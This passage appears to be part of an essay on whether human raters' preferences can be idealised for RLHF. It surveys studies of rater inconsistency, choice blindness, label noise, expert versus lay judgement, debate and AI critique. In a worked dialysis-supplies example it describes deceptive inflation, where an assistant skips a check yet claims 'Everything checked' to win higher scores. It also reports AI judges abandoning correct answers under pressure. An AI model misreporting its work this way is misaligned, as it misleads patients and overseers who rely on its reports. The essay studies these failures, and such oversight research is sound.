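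Small steps avoid the leap to an incomprehensible adviser, but the first self may reject the last even if each self approves of the next. Suppose a patient gives independence a weight of 0.6, and each self accepts any successor whose weight is within 0.05 of her own. Eight approved steps could lower the weight to 0.2, which the first self would reject. She could be given a veto, but she might then block conclusions that she would have accepted once she understood them.

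### The same kidney choices, days apart

Researchers can test whether people's preferences stay the same over a week, though they can't run these procedures on a real person for a thousand years. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, child dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons, and participants could take part in up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered to make people less likely to remember them.

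The findings cover the 404 of the 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. When a comparison was repeated, they gave their own less common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and varied more when the features were more evenly balanced.

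These rates are well below what guessing would produce. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from her more common answer about 34% of the time over six repetitions and 38% over ten. These figures are below 50% because her more common answer is whichever one the coin favoured. So most people seem to have had real preferences, but not fixed ones. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time at random, any two of her answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time. A developer who asks her only once can't tell whether he got her usual answer.

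Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether people were changing how they decided. The models from two sessions were less similar when more time had passed between them, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split people at the median on how steady their answers and their models were, which gave 147 people who were steady on both measures and 153 who were unsteady on both. The steady group came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them, while the unsteady group kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. An AI model trained on a person's own choices was wrong about 16 percentage points more often for the unsteady group, and its errors for that group mostly grew over time.

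We can't tell from the study how much of this was moral learning. If people's answers varied only through constant random noise, two answers from the same session should differ about as often as two given a week apart. Learning should move later answers in a consistent direction, but fatigue can do that too. The people who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired of reading about the other seven. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations and conclude that choices alone don't show why a preference changed. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well. A developer could show a participant her two conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by and why. She might make up the explanation on the spot, but she could at least say if one of the answers was a mistake.

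People who return for three or more sessions may also make steadier choices than those who drop out. A change over nine days of hypothetical choices is weak evidence of where years of reflection would lead.

### What convergence would settle

Some of the disagreement about idealised preferences is empirical. Railton's case for expecting definite answers works only if the order of learning makes no difference in the end. A developer could test a small part of this by giving all raters the same facts about dialysis, with half reading about home treatment first and half about clinic treatment first. If 80% of one group and 40% of the other choose home treatment, and the gap isn't due to chance, then the order made a difference to at least 40% of people.

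If 70% of both groups chose home, that would be weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Each rater can learn the facts for the first time only once, so the developer sees each rater's answer in only one order. Up to 60% of the raters might have answered differently in the other order, with the changes in each direction cancelling out. If 95% of both groups chose home, at most 10% of the raters could have answered differently. So equal averages are good evidence that individual raters have settled preferences only when both groups are nearly unanimous.

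If an idealised rater gave the same answer across different orders, representations and ways of deliberating, that would largely answer Velleman's objection and the worry about order, at least for the question tested. The answer would also be more credible evidence of what is good for the patient, unless all the procedures have the same blind spot. Carlsmith raises the extreme possibility that an idea takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, however hard they try to avoid it. All the versions would then agree on an answer that is still, in some sense, wrong.

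If a person's good is defined by her idealised preferences, convergence would supply the definite answer the definition needs. It would not explain why that answer has authority over her, which was Enoch's challenge. Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it.

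If the procedures failed to converge, full information would still rule out options that lose under all of them. Someone might argue that betting on convergence is safe. If reflection leads everyone to the same place, we gain by following it, and if it doesn't, we lose nothing because no answer was better than any other. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this holds only for people whose values are still unformed. A patient with no view on home or clinic risks little by deferring to a long process of reflection, but one who is certain she wants her evenings with her family could lose something she cares about to a process that might as easily have reached the opposite answer.

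## What present raters' answers show, and what inexperience costs

Raters can differ in the same way as these two patients. Suppose two raters both choose answer A (the clinic) over answer B (home). One firmly prefers the clinic because she believes home patients get no training. The other has no view and happened to click on A. Telling them that home patients do get training corrects the first rater's preference, but it may give the second a preference where she had none. The developer records the same choice from both, so he needs further tests to tell them apart.

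### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds and suggest how to detect each. Their examples come from two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful answering a prompt would be.

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion. The test is to ask the same question again later. One PRISM rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.
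- A constructed preference depends on which considerations come to mind at the time. The test is to ask the same thing in different words. One PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to a reworded version of it.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or a slip in doing it. Changing the order of the options can expose it, as can a high score for an obvious failure. When a chatbot merely repeated the user's sentence, one rater gave it 91.
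- A genuine preference survives repetition and rewording, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what she does.

These tests do not separate the kinds cleanly. A rater who changes her answer when asked again may have no opinion, or different real considerations may occur to her on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues decide such cases largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

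The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or specific tasks. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to idealise people's values, although it follows partly from how the researchers classified the cases. They also picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the figures do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

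Most answers were steadier than the examples suggest. When PluriHarms raters scored two prompts that made the same request in different words, the two scores were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17%. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave clearly different scores to 56% of similar pairs, but that figure seems to include different chatbots' answers to the same prompt, which a rater may reasonably score differently.

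Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost of a dataset, so developers could afford the simplest of these tests, but they would still have to choose a threshold. Suppose a developer repeats 20 comparisons and keeps only raters who give the same answer at least 15 times. A rater who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing, while one who repeats her answer 80% of the time on average has about an 80% chance. The rule therefore also drops about a fifth of the raters whose preferences are real but waver this much, even though their answers are still informative on the random-utility reading.

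### Dropping the inconsistent raters

*PluriHarms* (2026) contains 15,000 ratings, with 100 people each scoring 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues used it to see whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict. They report in their abstract that removing these raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

The 13.2 points is the difference in average rating between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Together these make 28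 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two.

"Inconsistent" also has a special meaning here, because PluriHarms raters did not score any prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of her ratings

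A value near 0 means she scores everything in the theme alike, and a value near 1 means her scores vary as much within the theme as they do across unrelated prompts.

Suppose a rater scores five privacy prompts at 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90. The variance of these scores is 1,000, and if random sets of her ratings have the same variance, her inconsistency is 1. Another rater scores the same prompts at 75, 75, 80, 85 and 85, which gives a variance of 20 and, with the same baseline, an inconsistency of 0.02. The first rater may be careless, or she may have noticed that some questions about privacy are harmless and others are not.

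More consistent raters also tended to judge prompts as more harmful (inconsistency and harm ratings had a correlation of −0.65), so filtering out inconsistent raters removes mostly lenient people. This improves the verdicts if those people were lenient because they paid little attention, but if they were drawing finer distinctions, the filter discards better judgements than it keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

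Even a perfect measure of consistency would miss some problems. Raters who understand "helpful" differently can each be entirely consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could bias many raters' answers in the same direction, which would look like agreement. They have not yet tested this.

A rater may answer consistently and still be wrong about the facts. The rater who believes that home patients get no training will choose the clinic next month too, however the developer words the question. She may well advise a friend with kidney failure to choose it. Her answer passes every test for a genuine preference, but it is also the clearest case for idealising, because her firm view rests on a false belief. Consistency tests can identify firm views like hers, but the developer needs another way to find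 the false belief.

### Swapping what people chose

People may not recognise their own judgements a moment after making them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this using choice blindness, a technique from psychology in which an experimenter secretly replaces what someone chose with what they rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public RLHF dataset. For ten of the pairs, participants then saw a single answer on a new page and were asked why they had chosen it. On four of these ten pages, the answer described as their choice was the one they had rejected.

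Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. Wu's page then displayed a worse answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

The other 91% of these choices were not necessarily arbitrary. In 34.5% of the swaps, the participant's reason matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they remembered something of their judgement even though they did not object. In another 21%, the reason matched the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Participants could not compare the two answers again, and people can forget unfamiliar text even if they had a reason to prefer it.

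Other evidence from the same experiment gives less support to the idea of a settled preference. Participants agreed with the dataset's original raters on only 56% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. For many of these pairs, then, there may be little shared preference to idealise.

People seem to hold on to their views better when they care about the subject. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people noticed 13% of swaps when choosing between faces, but a third to a half of swaps involving moral and political attitudes. The methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a rater's views on a moral question are a better starting point for idealisation than her choice between two explanations of the morning star.

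The 21% also matters for proposals to ask raters for their reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend after their kidney-allocation study. A rater can give a fluent, specific reason for a choice she did not make. Reasons may still help reveal a false belief, but they are weak evidence that she held the preference beforehand.

Replacing people with AI judges brings a different weakness. Wu tested fifteen models, none among today's strongest. Nine almost always objected when Wu calmly attributed the wrong choice to them. But when Wu attributed the right choice to them and pressed them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

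Wu did not train a reward model on the participants' answers. In a separate experiment, Wu swapped some of the labels in the dataset at random and trained reward models on the result. The Bradley-Terry formula shows what to expect. If 80% of raters prefer A, the gap between the two rewards is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Swapping 20% of the labels at random reduces A's share to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

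and the gap to ln(68/32), or about 0.75. The gap has nearly halved, but A still scores higher. A developer who checks only which answer scores higher will not notice any change.

Wu's results followed this pattern. The average gap halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Yet swapping 10% reduced the small model's accuracy on new comparisons by less than one percentage point. When Wu swapped half the labels, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, although the chosen answers' scores kept rising with the number of candidates.

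Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gap nearly destroyed the signal, whereas swapping those on the 30% with the largest gap left most of it intact. Real raters probably make the more damaging kind of error, since they waver most when two options are evenly balanced. But Wu chose the error rates, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels in existing datasets are wrong.

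### What people say they want and what they reward

A rater may have clear priorities that her ratings do not seem to follow. Before scoring, PRISM's participants said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, including being factual, safe and creative. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared these priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers. They looked at differences between answers to the same prompt so that question difficulty would not distort the results.

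Length was the feature most strongly associated with high scores, although the survey had not asked about it. Other things being equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. Cautions and caveats made almost no difference to scores, even though participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average.

Chen and colleagues show that whether people appear to know what they want depends heavily on how the qualities they value are measured. They first measured each quality by a simple feature of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for "factual and informative". On these measures, people who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, reward it any more. The researchers then used other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative each chatbot was. On this measure, people did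 give higher scores to chatbots that were strong on the qualities they had said mattered to them.

Raters' stated priorities seem to guide their scores, but raters judge partly by appearance whether an answer meets those priorities. For example, participants thought longer answers were more factual and informative. This supports a modest kind of idealisation, because the rater supplies the standard. If she prefers a long answer because she thinks it contains more facts, a developer can list the facts in both answers and let her choose again.

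Part of the preference for longer answers is taste, however. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their comments on other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. A rater who enjoys detail has not made a mistake, but her scores alone do not distinguish her from a rater who mistakes length for information.

Working out what a particular rater would prefer if she were better informed looks much harder. Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in how much people reward length and some other features. But participants had a median of only six conversations each, and estimates from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half (0.02 on average across the features). Personal information raised the accuracy of predictions about which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%, while a better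 model of all participants together raised it by 1.11 points. A developer who cannot work out what a person rewards now is poorly placed to predict what she would reward if she knew more.

Preferences look more solid in decisions that people make outside the rating task. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected millions of texts with real verdicts on them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or readers voted for a story. They trained some models to predict the verdicts from explicit criteria alone and others from both the criteria and the text. The models that used the text did better in every field, so people's verdicts follow shared patterns that the criteria miss. Explicit criteria could account for at least 85% of the preference the models captured in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but less in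 creative writing and peer review.

This is evidence against the view that people make up all their preferences on the spot, since people improvising independently would not produce shared patterns. It also gives developers a reason to be careful about idealising raters with a checklist, which may omit part of what people value. But the shared preferences could still be prejudices. An editor deciding on a real submission also usually knows more about it, and has more at stake, than someone paid to compare two chatbots' answers.

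### Lay people and experts

Researchers can look for the effects of inexperience by having people with different backgrounds judge the same AI answers. In the emotional-support study *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people judged how far chatbots' answers soothed, reframed and endorsed. The table shows how well they agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

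| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One lay person with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The lay figures are based on a different statistic from the others, and the expert figures come from only two experts and 60 answers, so small differences mean little. Still, lay people clearly agreed less with one another than the experts did, and their average matched the experts' only moderately.

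Hiring more lay raters would solve part of this problem. If single ratings have reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For soothing, averaging the ratings of ten lay people would raise r from 0.27 to 0.79, close to the agreement between the two experts. For endorsing, it would raise r from 0.08 to only 0.47. But these figures estimate how closely one group of lay raters would match another, and averaging does not remove errors that lay people share.

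Lay raters may also fail to reward what experts value. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) concerns answers for people whose abusers use technology against them, for instance by tracking their phones. Experts judged 22 answers to be perfect, but participants did not find these significantly more actionable than the flawed ones, as measured by how confident they felt about following the advice and how difficult that seemed. With so few perfect answers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The two groups may also have been judging different things, since correct advice can be hard to carry out.

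Experts also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), the most lenient and the strictest mental health experts differed by about 1.25 standard deviations in their scores for AI answers. One expert gave 92% of the answers a 2 for keeping appropriate boundaries, while another used scores from 3 to 5. The experts had different ideas of good practice, and each applied theirs consistently. A developer who idealises lay raters until they judge like an expert therefore still has to choose which expert's judgement to use as the standard.

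In other cases expertise makes less difference. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists rated answers by chatbots and by licensed therapists. Participants preferred the chatbots' answers on every quality measured. Those with more than ten years' personal experience of therapy rated one of the models more positively, but the effect of experience varied between models, so personal experience of a problem need not move ratings in a single direction.

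Even if experience does matter, adding a few experienced raters to a large pool will have little effect. Suppose 73% of healthy raters choose the clinic for the dialysis patient but only 40% of dialysis patients do. If 10 raters in 100 are patients, about 70% of the pool still chooses the clinic, and the reward gap falls only from about 1.0 to 0.8. Patients would have to make up about 70% of the pool before it split evenly between the two answers. The developer therefore has to decide how much experience should count, which can't be determined from agreement figures.

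### Patients and the public

Health researchers have long compared patients' judgements with other people's. In one common method, the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain condition. Someone who answers "seven" values the condition at 0.7. Patients often value their own condition more highly than do members of the public who only imagine having it.

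This difference can change whether an expensive treatment seems worth paying for. Suppose patients value life on dialysis at 0.7 and the public values it at 0.5. Ten more years on dialysis are then worth seven years in full health by the patients' judgement and five by the public's. When NICE assesses treatments, it normally has patients describe their health but uses the general public's values to score the descriptions. A developer who trains a medical assistant on healthy people's ratings makes a similar choice, perhaps without noticing.

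Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues found that healthy people underestimate how far dialysis patients adapt. But the study compared moods and did not measure what patients would trade for better health, so it does not show how much worse dialysis makes their lives overall. A patient can be as cheerful as her neighbours and still be willing to give up three of every ten years she has left for working kidneys, so that she could travel or stop planning her week around treatment.

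Even when patients and the public value exactly the same thing, a gap between them doesn't show who is right. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for idealising:

- The public may be missing facts. A short description of dialysis mentions the machine and the hours but not the rest of the week. In that case, the patients' judgement is better informed, and healthy raters would move towards it if they knew more.
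- The two groups may use the scale differently. A patient who calls her health "good" may mean good for someone on dialysis. Here there may be no real disagreement to resolve.
- Patients may have come to care about different things. Someone who used to live for hiking may now value evenings with friends. She knows what her life is like, but she judges it by preferences that a healthy person does not yet have.
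- Patients may have lowered their expectations. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, which is a preference that someone has fitted to the options she has, so that she stops wanting what seems out of reach.

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A patient who has dialysis at a clinic because her flat is too small for a home machine might similarly say that she never wanted one. If she moves to a larger flat and asks about home dialysis the next day, she had probably adapted her earlier preference to what was possible. If she still prefers the clinic after moving, it is harder to tell, because she may have learned to enjoy the company there or may have stopped imagining anything else.

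Adaptive preferences complicate proposals that give experienced people the final say. The experience that taught the patient what clinic sessions are like may also have lowered her hopes. A healthy rater has not lowered her hopes this way, but she doesn't know what the sessions are like. Giving her all the patient's experience might lower her hopes too.

It would also be wrong to dismiss patients' contentment as adaptive whenever it surprises healthy people. Adjusting one's aims to one's circumstances is often sensible, and a person who could not do it would be miserable for no benefit. Calling contentment adaptive is more convincing when there is independent evidence of the constraint, such as the small flat, and when the abandoned wish returns once the constraint is gone.

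A developer can avoid part of the problem by asking patients narrower questions. Patients know best how tired they feel after a session, how long the training seemed and whether their partner coped. The developer can check these answers against one another, and they depend less on what patients have learned to hope for. A patient's answer to "Is life on dialysis good?" combines what she knows with what she has given up wanting. Healthy raters who learn the narrower facts can correct many of their false beliefs, but they still have to decide how much a free afternoon is worth to a patient who has stopped expecting one.

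## Whether information, help and time improve raters' judgements

A rater often doesn't know what the AI system did, because she sees its final message and little of the work behind it. Lang and co-authors proved in 2024 that ordinary RLHF can in such cases reward a system for looking better than it is. Extra time or expertise may not help the rater, because she isn't shown the information she needs.

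### Judging by the final message

Suppose an AI assistant orders supplies for a patient on home dialysis, and the rater sees only its closing message. A fully correct order is worth 10 to the patient, and an order with half the items right is worth 5. The assistant can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | True value | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the order and just writes "Done" | 10 | 7 |
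| Skips the check and writes "Everything checked" | 5 | 9 |
| Checks the order and explains every item | 8 | 8 |

The rater guesses that about 70% of the items are right when she reads "Done", and believes that 90% are when she reads "Everything checked". The long explanation convinces her completely but takes the patient ten minutes to read, which lowers its value by 2.

Training towards the rater's score favours the false claim. Lang and co-authors call this deceptive inflation, and it can happen without the system intending to deceive. If the developer blocks false claims, training favours the long explanation, although the patient would be better off with "Done". They call this second failure overjustification, in which the system gives up some real value to make its good work visible.

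The general proof uses the fact that the rater's score minus the true value equals her overestimation minus her underestimation. The highest-scoring system has at least as high a score as the truly best system and at most as high a true value, so unless the two tie on both, its score minus its true value is larger. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. In the table, moving from "Done" to "Everything checked" raises the overestimation from 0 to 4 and cuts the underestimation from 3 to 0.

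### Working back from what the rater believed

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes thought it had done so when it was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded it. If the developer had known what they believed, he could have credited their approval to grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this kind of correction succeeds. They describe outcomes by features and assume that the rater values each feature at a fixed rate:

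true value = sum of (how far each feature is present × how much she values it)

rater's score = sum of (how far she believes it is present × how much she values it)

For the dialysis supplies, the features are the share of items that are right, worth c, and the minutes of reading, worth t each. The score of 9 for "Everything checked" gives 0.9c = 9, so c is 10. The score of 8 for the long explanation gives c + 10t = 8, so t is −0.2. If the developer applies these two numbers to what the assistant really did, he gets the true values of 10, 5 and 8, so he has recovered the right reward even though the rater was misinformed.

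This requires enough variety in raters' beliefs. If the rater had only seen short messages, none of her scores would depend on t, and the developer couldn't tell whether long explanations were worth reading. Lang and Forré call a model of the rater's beliefs complete when no such ambiguity remains. The model is complete if, for example, her beliefs about what she sees span, in the linear-algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

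The developer must also model the rater's beliefs correctly. Suppose he wrongly assumes that the two short messages convinced her only half as much as they did. His model still fits her scores perfectly, but its estimate of c becomes 20 and its estimate of t becomes −1.2. It then values the three behaviours at 20, 10 and 8, and ranks the false claim above the honest explanation. As in Dai and Fleisig's model of biased raters, the developer can't separate the rater's values from her mistakes using the scores alone, so he needs other evidence of what she believed.

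In practice, nobody has a list of the features that raters care about. Lang and Forré prove that a developer can use a different model of the rater if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this. Even a perfect version would correct only the rater's false beliefs about what happened, so if she cares more about safety than the patient does, that difference would remain.

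### Opposing AI debaters

A developer can also help the rater before she answers. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Proponents hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time.

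*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early studies of debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people with a reading-comprehension test. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. But in 2024, when the debaters had no such extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

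*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The judges, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave a first answer, questioned the AI systems over three rounds and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single AI adviser.

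The advantage of debate was largest among people with mainstream views, who were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debates than after sessions with a single adviser. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. The adviser did most harm to people who started out right. When it argued for the wrong answer, only about half of them kept their correct view.

This comparison depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges finished with about 84% accuracy when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% when it didn't. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would finish at about 70%, the same as after a debate. So people clearly do better with a debate than with an adviser that is wrong half the time, but they might not do better than with an AI that gives its best answer.

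Carro and colleagues used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case. Roughly half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy on specific claims from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

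The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the percentages correspond to only 53 correct judges out of 92 at the end, which is not clearly better than chance on a question with two possible answers. The debate group also started lower than the group with the adviser, so part of its larger gain may be due to an unlucky start.

Combining people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This is a problem for proposals that treat group discussion as an improvement in itself. People may gain more from hearing both sides and then voting separately.

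Debate helped AI judges less reliably. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion helped seven-judge panels drawn from five different AI models but not panels of seven copies of one model, which is discouraging for schemes such as HCH that rely on many copies of a single judge. In panels of copies, members whose answer lacked a majority abandoned it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. These copies differed only in the beliefs the researchers had given them, so the result may not apply to copies of a careful person.

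### Checking an AI that is usually right

Real raters often know which answer the AI chose, and they have good reason to think it is probably right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people in this position. Participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. The questions were about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), so few people could answer them from their own knowledge.

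In one study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after chatting with an AI model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting the AI's original answer. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both options, which made no significant difference overall but helped when the AI was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up to check that answer. The list is close to an AI critique, in which a system helps people find faults in an answer. Experts confirmed that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one item on the list could have led a non-expert towards the truth.

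The list did not help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, again no better than always trusting GPT-4. Doing research also made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a plausible explanation. A person who expects the AI to be right may look for evidence that it is and stop once she finds some.

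Beating a good AI is harder than it looks. If the AI is right 75% of the time, and a rater keeps a share k of its right answers and corrects a share r of its wrong ones, her accuracy is

0.75 × k + 0.25 × r

If an AI is right 75% of the time and a rater keeps 95% of its right answers, she has to correct more than 15% of the wrong ones to do better than accepting everything. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same rater would have to correct more than 95% of its mistakes. Overall accuracy may therefore be the wrong test where a rare mistake is dangerous. The developer of a medical assistant might accept some false alarms from raters who had read arguments for both sides, if those raters also caught more of the errors that could injure someone.

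Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the AI for longer did worse. People may have succeeded by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the AI's. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, so it will help less as AI systems improve.

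### Teaching people how to compare

Some of the problems developers face come from how raters turn their values into choices. RLHF has to assume a rule for this, called a preference model, but raters may follow a different one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change raters' behaviour to match the assumed rule.

Their participants compared short journeys in a simple delivery game. Each move costs a point, each coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose a vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. On route X, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up three coins. On route Y, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing. Two rules for comparing the routes give opposite results:

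- The partial-return rule adds up the points within the clip. X scores 0 and Y scores −3, so X is better.
- The regret rule asks how much each route falls short of the best possible play. From the end of X the vehicle is 13 moves from the goal, so it can finish with 37 points in total. From the end of Y it is seven moves away and can finish with 40. If 40 is the best possible total, X has a regret of 3 and Y has none, so Y is better.

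With the usual logistic formula, a difference of 3 gives a 95% chance of choosing the better route. A rater who follows the regret rule will therefore nearly always choose Y. If the algorithm assumes partial return, it will infer from the same choices that she dislikes coins.

The researchers taught everyone how the game was scored. They then showed some people the partial return or the regret of each route, and taught others to calculate one of these quantities. In a further experiment, they changed only the wording of the question, which was originally "Which path do you prefer?"

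Showing participants the hidden quantities moved their choices significantly towards whichever rule the researchers had targeted, even without instructions to use the numbers. It also made the algorithm more likely to learn a reward that led to nearly perfect play. Developers can't show these quantities in practice, because they would already need to know the rewards they are trying to learn.

Teaching also had a significant effect, with ten people in each group. However, only the regret group's choices led to better rewards than untrained people's choices. The partial-return group followed its rule more closely, but the rewards the algorithm learned from its choices still performed relatively poorly. Training can therefore make raters more predictable without improving what the algorithm learns from them.

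The training also transferred poorly. When people learned a rule in the delivery game and then compared routes in a different game, with a spaceship and new scoring, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret had none. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game tired people. Untrained people were already close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement. Rewording the question was the easiest intervention and the least reliable, with significant effects only for some rules in some settings.

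Raters could face the same choice of rule when they judge one message in a long conversation with a dialysis patient. A reassuring reply may look best on its own, while a question about her home and work leaves the assistant better able to help her later. A developer can teach raters to consider the rest of the conversation. But nobody can give them a point value for the patient's independence, whereas all the participants in the delivery game knew how many points everything was worth.

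### A second look

Extra time might help even without new facts. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models do a task, then look at it again alongside an earlier answer and decide whether to change that answer. The three tasks were guessing from a film review how many stars out of ten the reviewer gave, picking the reasoning that fits a given answer to a maths problem, and answering questions about the order of events.

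| | People, first pass | People, second pass | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings (average squared error) | 2.43 | 2.00 | 17.8% |
| Maths reasoning (accuracy) | 83.0% | 88.0% | 6.0% |
| Order of events (accuracy) | 38.2% | 40.0% | 4.7% |

The last column gives relative changes, so the 4.7% gain on the order-of-events task is only 1.8 percentage points. On that task and the maths task, the second pass helped more when the researchers took a majority vote among several people. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.3% to 97.6% on maths and from 44.8% to 58.0% on the order of events. On the film ratings, voting reduced the relative gain to 13.7%.

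All five main AI models got worse at the film ratings, with errors growing by 5% to 29%, and changed little on the other tasks. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 separately on the maths task, where its score fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. None of these models is among today's strongest, so newer ones may do better.

Tao and colleagues argue that the models failed because rereading an answer gave them no new information about whether it was right, so they mostly produced another version. On the film reviews, the new version may also drift towards the model's usual rating. Rereading the answers more times did not help. When the researchers told the models which maths answers were wrong, the two strongest corrected 37% and 41% of them, slightly more than the 33% expected from picking one of the remaining options at random. Two others corrected only about 17%.

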